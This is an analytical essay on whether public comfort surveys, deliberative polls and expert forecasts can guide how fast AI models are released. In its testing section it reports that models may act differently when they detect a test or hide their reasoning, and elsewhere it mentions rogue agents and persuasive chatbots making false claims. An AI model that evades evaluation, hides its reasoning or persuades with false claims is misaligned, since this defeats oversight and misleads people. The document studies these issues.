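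Each reading probably fits some users, but a decision-maker can't infer from either how fast AI should advance. Someone who gives up a chatbot loses its help without noticeably slowing the industry, so people can consistently use one and still want every company to slow down. People also distinguish their own interests from everyone else's. In Pew's February survey, 23% expected AI to be good for them personally, but only 16% expected it to be good for society. And people's use of AI can reveal their preferences only about models companies have already released.

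US trends suggest that wider use of AI does not by itself make a population more comfortable with it, although advocates of iterative deployment expect comfort to grow with experience. Between August 2024 and June 2026, chatbot use in the US rose by about half, but the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that frequent users in Gallup's international survey tended to trust AI more and worry less. Gallup could not tell whether using AI had reassured them or whether people who already trusted it were more willing to use it.

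### What "too fast" means for one release

Knowing that 64% of adults think AI is developing too quickly does very little to help a regulator decide whether a company may release a particular model next month. Pew asked about AI "advancing", AP-NORC asked about AI technology "developing", and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a question about the *use* of AI. About six in ten people gave the same answer each time, so they seem to be expressing a general feeling about AI rather than judging a specific speed.

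The regulator also cannot use a figure that stays in the low sixties to distinguish one release from another. If it blocked a model because most people thought AI was moving too fast, it would have the same reason to block later models, however safe they were.

People also want AI to slow down for different reasons, and a delay would address only some of them. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In February, 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Two months of extra safety testing might reduce the danger from a rogue agent but would do almost nothing for someone worried about losing an accounting job.

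Distrust may be another reason people answer "too fast." Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Moffat and Zhang found that trust helped determine whether residents accepted a mine. If AI is similar, some people who answer "too fast" may really want someone else to control the pace. Independent testing could satisfy them better than a delay chosen by the companies.

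Many respondents are also thinking of a different technology from the one the regulator has to judge. When Pew asked what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face. Almost everyone had heard of AI, but half of them only "a little". In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe a similar pattern in 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. People generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT".

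Survey answers can be useful even when respondents lack technical knowledge. Lau and Nugroho found that many people who had never used AI still gave reasoned views about it. A teacher does not need to understand how a model works to know that the school has had no time to adapt to it. Surveys can therefore help with broad choices, such as whether the law should require safety tests, but they cannot show whether a given model has passed one.

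### Sudden shifts and party loyalties

Public comfort with AI does not seem to follow the actual danger. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, to 52% the following summer. It then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years, even as models became more capable and went from writing essays to carrying out cyberattacks. The burst of attention after ChatGPT's launch seems to have moved opinion more than everything since.

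Quinnipiac's figures hardly changed between March and September 2026, even though Amodei called for a slower pace in September and the news that month was full of warnings about rogue agents. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% answered "too quickly", almost the same as Pew's 63% in February, although comparing two pollsters' questions is a rough way to detect change.

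YouGov found more change in opinion. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September. In the UK, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of similar warnings. Warnings may therefore affect some of people's worries quickly without much changing their overall view of AI. A decision-maker who polled during such a week might get a different answer from one who waited a month.

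American opinion is also dividing along party lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a much wider gap than YouGov had found in early summer.

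The change of president probably explains part of this. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose 20 points to 74%. Some of that shift is reasonable, because the danger from AI depends partly on who regulates it. But a new president does not make the same model safer for one party's voters and more dangerous for the other's. If public comfort controlled releases, an election could change their pace even if no one had learned anything new about the models.

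### Differences between countries

People in most other countries feel better about AI than Americans do. In September, Gallup and Microsoft published results from the first 37 countries in a survey that will eventually cover 140. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. The three countries where positive feelings did not outweigh negative ones were the US, Egypt and Palestine, according to Gault. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that worry was also high in the Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta, and suggested that people already living with stress or conflict may carry those feelings over to AI.

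Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in a favourable result, but Gallup has explained how it chose its questions. It first tried asking whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried". Many interviewees rejected the choice, including an Indian participant who was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup then asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, such as happiness or worry. It asked these questions only of people who had heard of AI, a median of 81% across the 37 countries.

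Pew's international surveys give a gloomier impression. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% of adults were mainly concerned about AI's growing use and 16% were mainly excited. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a new Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about jobs and inequality.

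Gallup's and Pew's findings may be compatible. Many people feel both hope and worry about AI, and Gallup's method lets them report both, while Pew asks which is stronger. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that excitement and nervousness are nearly equal worldwide and often occur in the same people. Both feelings can also rise together. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, and the share who said the products made them nervous rose to 52%.

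These differences make it hard to use public comfort to decide how fast to release a model that companies will sell worldwide. The US is home to most of the companies discussed here, and its public is among the least comfortable in Gallup's survey. Following American opinion would make people in countries that mostly welcome AI wait, while following world opinion would give Americans less say over their own companies than they have over a local power station.

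### Changing the answers without changing the risk

Advertising is the most familiar way to change a comfort score, and groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation can already afford it. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

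Political advertisements usually have small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports tests of 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, seeing one changed people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point. Opinions about AI may be easier to change, because they are less tied to party and most people have held them for only a few years.

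Chatbots can be much more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them. Compared with a control group, the average setup moved people by about 9 points across 707 issues. The most persuasive setup moved them by about 16 points, or 26 among those who had disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with one of the models, a little over a third of the effect remained.

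Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which technique to use made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the claims were wrong.

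The participants had agreed to take part and were paid, so the effects would probably be smaller among people who could close the chat window. Still, AI companies can reach people in a way mining companies never could, because half of American adults already use chatbots. A chatbot that gave slightly too optimistic answers about AI safety could make people more comfortable with AI without any advertising, and outsiders might find it hard to notice.

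A company can change people's minds about AI without manipulating them, for example by publishing sound evidence that its model is safe. If people became more comfortable because of that evidence, their comfort would be a better guide to the risk than before. Comfort becomes a worse guide when people respond to charm, repetition or false claims.

Fake respondents can also change a survey's result. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI program that completes online surveys while posing as a person. It takes on an age, education level and place of residence, keeps track of its earlier answers, and imitates human reading speed, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions pollsters use to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood calculated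 that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls from before the 2024 US election.

The same arithmetic shows how vulnerable a comfort threshold could be. In a poll of 2,140 people where 64% answered "too quickly", adding about 600 fake respondents who gave other answers would lower that figure to 50% and, at Westwood's price, cost $30. A pollster's weighting would change the exact number, but the cost would still be trivial compared with the value of releasing a frontier model a month earlier.

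AP-NORC's own poll would be much harder to attack this way because it uses a probability panel. Pollsters recruit such a panel by contacting randomly chosen households, often by post, so an outsider cannot sign up hundreds of invented people. Anyone can volunteer for an opt-in panel. Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to its probability panel and found 3%. YouGov draws its samples from volunteers and adjusts them to match the population, so its figures deserve more caution than Pew's or AP-NORC's.

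But a probability panel is slower and more expensive to run, and a genuine member can still let an AI program fill in the answers. Pollsters can reduce that risk by interviewing some people by telephone or in person and comparing the results with the online ones. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers and, like Pew's mostly online surveys, finds more negative than positive views of AI. That agreement makes it unlikely that fake respondents created Americans' unease.

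None of these checks protects against persuasion, because a real person convinced by a misleading chatbot will answer a survey honestly. Pollsters can at least keep their questions the same from year to year, and governments can make companies disclose what they spend on influencing opinion. A deliberative poll may offer more protection.

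## Does a deliberative poll give a better signal than a survey?

A deliberative poll offers some protection against one-sided persuasion, because participants hear opposing arguments before giving their final answers. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method in the late 1980s. Democracy Technologies reports that organisers have used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Stanford's lab has run over 150 deliberative polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), which proposes the polls' results as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people's opinions.

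### How the method works

In October 2023 the lab ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots for Meta, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the procedure:

1. The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 adults, of whom 5,476 said they were interested in joining the discussions.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of the interested people to take part and put the other 1,502 in a control group.
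3. Participants received written and video briefings with arguments for and against 38 proposals. An advisory committee had checked the material.
4. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members and stepped in if anyone was uncivil. On this platform each turn lasts up to 45 seconds, as *Beyond Polarization* (2026) explains.
5. Each group agreed on questions, which a panel of experts with competing views answered in front of everyone.
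6. Participants and the control group took a second survey, which 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls completed.

People in the control group saw the same news over the same weeks but did not deliberate. If participants' opinions changed and the controls' did not, the event probably caused the change. The comparison cannot show whether the briefing was fair, since a slanted briefing would also produce this result.

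An ordinary survey measures what people think now, however little attention they have paid to the subject. Fishkin's method aims to find out what they would think if they had a good opportunity to learn about it and discuss it. The result is hypothetical for everyone who did not take part. A government that wants to know which policy fits people's considered values may find it more useful than a survey. But a government that wants to know whether people will put up with a release next month should look at the survey, because a social licence depends on acceptance by the actual public, and the people who might protest or boycott will not have read the briefing.

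The result also depends on who takes part. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov first interviewed did. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative. But 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event. Ten months later, Pew found that only 33% of US adults had used one. The two questions differed, but a gap this large suggests the forum attracted people unusually familiar with AI.

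### Deliberative polls on AI

Meta and Stanford held a second forum on generative AI in October 2024, about how proactive and humanlike AI agents should be. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033. At a third forum in November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses and other wearables. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared all three forums and found that participants in every country saw AI's effect on their lives more positively after deliberating. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey.

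The American results show that people can become more positive about AI and stricter about how companies use it at the same time:

| Views of US participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: AI has a positive impact | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2023: chatbots replicate biases in their training data | 57.3% | 69.0% |
| 2023: chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 43.7% | 34.0% |
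| 2025: AI has a positive impact | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| 2025: there should be no rules on using AI glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| 2025: workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% |

A single comfort score would have shown the rise in positive feeling but not the growing demand for rules. Deliberation also helped people form an opinion. The share with no view on whether AI glasses should decide on their own when to record fell from 13% before the 2025 forum to 4% afterwards. Support barely changed, but opposition rose from 55% to 73%.

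A separate forum in November 2025 brought together Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the US and India discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get a person's approval before completing an action. These findings help a product designer more than knowing that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. But the forums mostly covered how AI products should behave, so they provide little evidence about how fast companies should release frontier models.

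Nesta, a British research foundation, has used deliberative polling to judge particular AI tools for public services. It turns the results into a "social readiness" label, which shows how confident the public is in a tool and what safeguards people want. In its first trial, 144 people assessed Consult, a government tool for analysing responses to public consultations. In the second, 137 people assessed Magic Notes, which records and summarises social workers' meetings. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports that, among the 101 participants chosen to reflect the general public, 83% felt positive about Magic Notes and 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Among all participants, 89% wanted human oversight.

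These results are much more favourable than those of ordinary polling. Peach's *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* cites a survey in which 41% of the UK public called AI in the public sector "dangerous or unproven" and 29% called it transformative. But that survey asked about public-sector AI in general, while the workshops asked about one note-taking tool that leaves decisions to a social worker. Deliberation and the narrower question may both have made people more comfortable. Nesta also found that participants were less concerned about Magic Notes than they had been about AI tools in general at the start, but that comparison also mixes the effect of deliberation with the effect of a narrower question.

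None of these exercises is known to have changed a frontier model's release date. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, said Meta was publishing the chatbot forum's results so that companies, researchers and governments could benefit. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what participants wanted but names no product that a company delayed or redesigned in response. Both developers in Nesta's trials accepted all of the public's recommendations, which is an effect on deployment. But more than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when the sessions took place, and some participants asked why nobody had consulted the public sooner. Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023), in *What do the public think about AI?*, warn that consulting people as a tick-box exercise can damage trust in the eventual decision.

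### South Korea's panel on two nuclear reactors

South Korea has used a deliberative poll to decide the pace of another technology, nuclear power. Moon Jae-in became president in 2017 after promising to halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The work was almost 30% complete and had cost about $1.4 billion, so his decision to stop it met strong opposition. Moon suspended construction for three months and left the decision to a panel of citizens.

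Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, describes the process. A committee of nine people from outside government surveyed about 20,000 citizens. From the 5,981 who were willing to take part, it chose 500 at random, matching the population's gender, age and views on the reactors. The panel had a month to study. Its 70-page sourcebook included one chapter by supporters of the reactors and one by opponents, and their order was reversed in half the copies. Nuclear experts checked the numbers in both chapters but not the other arguments. Participants also watched video lectures from each side, then met for three days in October to hear presentations, talk in groups of nine or ten, and question both sides.

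In the final survey, 59.5% of the 471 remaining participants wanted construction to resume and 40.5% wanted it to stop for good, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. The 19-point lead was well outside the 3.6-point margin of error. The result was advisory, but Moon accepted it two days later and asked that the people who had voted for his promise respect the result, as World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports.

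The panel also favoured less nuclear power in the long run, with 53.2% wanting the country to reduce its use, 35.5% to keep it at the same level and 9.7% to expand it. This is compatible with finishing the two reactors, which is a separate decision from planning the country's future energy supply. Participants rated safety as their most important concern, at 6.7 out of 7, and a stable electricity supply second, at 6.3. VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* reports that a stable supply was a main reason for resuming. Completing the reactors would protect the supply, and building fewer later would address worries about safety. Critics of the suspension had also emphasised the money already spent, which was a reason to finish these two reactors but not to start others.

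The two majorities may have included different people. Based on the percentages, at least about 13% of the panel wanted both to finish the reactors and to reduce nuclear power, and the true share was probably larger. Moon followed both majorities by resuming construction and ruling out new reactors. A panel on AI might similarly accept the release of a model a company has already trained but want slower development of the next one.

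Deliberation may not have changed the main result. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among participants who had taken a side, support for resuming was 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% after they had studied the material and 59.2% after the three-day meeting. The committee's chairman said that support had risen in every age group, especially among people in their twenties and thirties. Both can be true if undecided participants gradually chose sides in about the same proportions as everyone else. An ordinary survey would then have found the same winner, but it would not have shown how undecided people would choose after studying the question, and it would have given a president a much weaker reason to give up an election promise.

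### How arguments change people's estimates of AI risk

Arguments about AI can also make people more worried. In March 2026, Harvard University hosted a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. Attendees estimated, before and after the event, the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded.

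Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The less familiar they were with the subject, the more their answers tended to rise:

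| Familiarity with arguments about AI risk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

About an hour of discussion can therefore change how dangerous people say AI is, particularly if they are new to the subject. But these attendees had chosen to hear a talk about extinction, and half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys. There was also no control group. News is unlikely to have changed many minds within an hour, but some people may have raised their estimates because a speaker had just argued for a high one. The expert result is based on two people out of ten. Soares made the main case, so the event was less balanced than a deliberative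 poll is meant to be.

The Harvard audience became more worried, while participants in Meta's forums became more positive. The two groups heard about different aspects of AI and answered different questions, so the results are compatible, but they show that learning about AI does not push everyone's opinion in one direction. Field Reid and colleagues report a British survey in which people who felt better informed were less likely to see facial recognition and targeted advertising as beneficial. A decision-maker could therefore try to get the verdict they want by choosing what participants learn about.

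### Who writes the briefing?

The organisers of Shin-Kori dealt with this problem by letting each side write its own case, but the order of events may still have influenced the panel. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) analysed participants' written suggestions for what the government should do next. Local residents, businesses and land came up 189 times, although the study material had hardly covered compensation for residents, with one video lecture mentioning it for about five seconds. But just before the final survey, a speaker against the reactors had described residents demanding to be moved away from another plant. Kim and Yim conclude that participants gave too much weight to what they had heard last. The timing fits that explanation, but the participants may just have found the argument convincing, and most of them still voted to finish the reactors.

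Company-funded polls also raise the question of who chooses the subject. Meta selected the countries for its 2023 forum. Nesta's advisory group included people from Beam, which makes Magic Notes, and from the government unit that developed Consult. In *Understanding AI Adoption* (2026), Stanford's lab described a July 2026 symposium on trust in AI and the obstacles to adopting it, to which it had invited industry leaders. None of this proves that a briefing was biased, and developers know things about their tools that participants need to hear. Outside organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the material for the forum with several companies. But reviewers who correct a briefing may not be able to add a question that the sponsor left out, such as whether the company should wait. A poll meant to influence release dates would be more credible if an independent body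 set its questions and critics of the industry wrote part of the briefing.

### How long do the results last?

The second survey usually follows soon after the discussions, so it cannot show what participants will think a year later. The American forums suggest that public opinion can also change after the poll. In 2023, 49.8% of participants saw AI as having a positive impact before deliberating. In 2025, a new group started at 38.2% and reached only 47.2% after deliberating. These were different people, so the figures don't show that anyone forgot what they had learned. But a decision-maker who relied on the 2023 result in 2025 would have overestimated how positive even an informed group was.

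Organisers could repeat the poll regularly, or ask about principles that may change more slowly than general feelings about AI. At the wearables forum, 86% wanted AI glasses to record only when the user told them to. When the same people imagined such glasses being common in ten years, 83% still did. That is some evidence of a stable preference, though their views might change if the glasses actually became common. Shin-Kori involved one decision about two reactors, whereas AI companies keep releasing new models, so the age of a result matters more for AI.

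### Will everyone else accept the verdict?

Moon's government tried to involve people outside the panel by holding debates around the country, broadcasting arguments between academics and publishing the minutes of the committee's meetings. Critics still said that stopping construction beforehand had put pressure on participants to vote against the reactors. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) argued that the panel had too little time and that the process neglected people living near the plant. Participants complained that an hour was too short for a discussion among nine or ten people, especially since they spent much of it agreeing on questions.

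A later South Korean consultation, about storing nuclear waste at the Wolseong plant, had more trouble being accepted. It found 81.4% support, but anti-nuclear groups called it invalid because it had excluded people from the nearby city of Ulsan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. The same article quotes the organisers as replying that they had invited Ulsan's civic groups, which boycotted the process. The large majority did not settle the argument because the two sides disagreed about who should have taken part. That disagreement would be much harder to resolve for an AI model that people will use in many countries.

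A decision-maker can improve the chances of acceptance by agreeing in advance on who will take part and what will happen to the result. Many people seem to want consultation. In a Nesta poll, 77% of UK adults thought it important or essential to consult the public before introducing an AI tool in social care. Whether a few hundred people may accept a serious risk for everyone else is a separate moral question.

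### Can it keep up with AI releases?

The Shin-Kori process lasted three months, and the utility expected the suspension to cost about $88 million. Meta's 2023 forum took place over a weekend in October, but the full results did not come out until the following April. The report on the November 2025 wearables forum appeared in June 2026. By comparison, OpenAI put Astra on sale within about a month of its warning about the model.

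Deliberation can be faster. Nesta ran all 18 workshops on Consult in two weeks, and each workshop on Magic Notes lasted about three and a half hours. The Collective Intelligence Project has collected views from 1,103 people in 69 countries by surveying them and letting them vote on each other's ideas. It describes this as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll. These approaches save time mostly by covering a narrower subject or giving up a representative sample.

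Simulating the participants would be faster still, but Jang and colleagues found that it gave the wrong answer. They used six AI models to simulate the Shin-Kori panel. For each model, they created 498 characters based on real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. Before the briefing, support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% in the real panel. After the debates, a majority in all six simulations supported stopping construction, although the models had information that the real panel had chosen to continue. The characters' opinions changed almost as much when they could not see each other's arguments, so the debate caused little of the change.

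The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, and the real panel had more time and material, so a better simulation may be possible. *Habermolt* (2026) instead has each AI agent start from a living person's views and deliberate for that person, which avoids inventing a citizen from a few demographic facts. But the person may not agree with the agent's conclusion, and checking with everyone would use up some of the time saved.

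A more practical way to keep up is to hold a deliberative poll before any particular model is ready and ask which conditions releases should meet. Participants in the forum on AI agents had begun to do this when they said an agent should get approval before completing a risky action. A panel could spend several months on such conditions, and a regulator could then apply them to many models. Specialists would still have to test whether each new model met them, and the panel's work would be only as useful as those tests.

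## How reliable are expert estimates of AI risk?

A citizens' panel can decide that no company should release a model that could shut down a power grid, but it needs specialists to find out whether a given model could do so. The term "expert risk estimate" covers several kinds of judgement, and some are much more useful than others for deciding when to release a model.

| Kind of estimate | What it measures | What it could guide |
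|---|---|---|
| Test of one model | Whether the model can or will do something dangerous under test conditions | The release of that model |
| Company risk report | How much danger the company thinks remains after its safeguards | The release of that model, and its use inside the company |
| Structured ranking of risks | Which kinds of harm specialists consider most serious | The general pace, and which dangers to test for |
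| Probability forecast | The chance of a disaster by a given year | The general pace |

A forecast of catastrophe by 2050 is not enough to decide whether a company should release a model next month. The forecast covers every model built over the next 24 years, so delaying one would hardly change it. A test result applies to a single model, but evaluators have to test each new model from scratch.

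### Testing one model

Evaluators give a model tasks related to a possible harm, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how often it succeeds. A success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because better instructions or more computing time might have led to a success. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that this behavior was becoming more common and that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The employees in Mills's report described a similar problem with models that hid their reasoning.

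Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is in practice. The research group METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of this kind with OpenAI and Google data on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a test with clear instructions. But a model too unreliable for office work may still be dangerous, because a criminal can let it fail many times and needs only one success.

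A company risk report combines test results with a judgement about safeguards. OpenAI's preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking abilities was specific enough for the company to act on, but to sell the model a month later, the company also had to judge that the safeguards would hold. An outsider with access to the model could repeat a hacking test, but would find it much harder to check how OpenAI's managers weighed their remaining doubts.

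### Ranking 24 risks

The Delphi method collects anonymous judgements in several rounds. After each round, researchers show the experts everyone's answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. They published the results in June 2026, but ran the three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They first assumed that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risk, then that they would take "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity:

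| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

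Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new measures. The definition of a catastrophe was broad, so these estimates are less alarming than they look. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss (which a single severe hurricane can cause), and comparable damage to things like privacy or democracy. Experts may have had different events in mind, such as a pandemic or a banking crisis. Adding the 18 probabilities together would also be wrong, because one event could belong to several categories.

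The order of the top five means little because their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, and the margins of error for their probabilities overlap. The ranking is better evidence that experts consider all five serious. Experts also thought that pragmatic measures would more than halve the danger from competition. For decisions about pace, this estimate supports rules for the whole industry more than a delay to any one model.

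Of the experts who gave an employer, nine (4%) worked at frontier AI companies and 45% worked at universities, so most of the panel had little to gain from a particular company's success. But they also had less access to the unreleased models that worry the companies' own staff, and they answered before the agent attacks of 2026.

### Forecasting a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey of May and June 2026, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. Experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it can match or surpass the best humans by then.

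The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the experts' overall estimates with those of four leading AI models, which the institute asked a similar question in September. All figures below are medians.

| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
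| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These estimates are an easy way to track how news affects a forecast, but they aren't an independent check on the experts' estimates, because the models were trained on what people have written about AI risk.

Different definitions explain most of the gap between the institute's experts, who put the worst risk by 2030 at 0.3%, and the Delphi panel, whose figure was about 70 times higher at 21.5%. The institute asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. It also asked about a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2050 at 62%, with a quarter of that chance falling before 2031, which implies a chance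 of roughly 15% by the end of 2030. The Delphi panel still looks more pessimistic, since it gave a higher figure for a single category of risk and a far higher death toll, though its definition also included harms to rights and democracy.

### Earlier surveys and the 2022 tournament

Before these panels, the most widely quoted figures came from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was about three times as high because a minority gave very high estimates.

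The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether discussion would bring estimates of AI risk closer together. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants debated for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group changed the other's estimates much.

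The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Waiting a few years for more evidence may therefore leave the two sides almost as far apart as they are now.

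People within each group disagree too, and individual experts are unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first paper on its panel, attributes about half the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if a government could identify the best-informed expert, that expert's forecast would still cover a wide range of outcomes.

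### How wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues gave different researchers different versions of the same question. The median answer was 5% among those asked about AI "advances" causing extinction or a similar loss of power, and 10% among those asked about people's inability to control AI causing the same outcome. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

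The same survey found an even larger gap over timing. Researchers gave even odds that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2047. When asked about occupations instead, they gave even odds that machines could take over all of them by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together.

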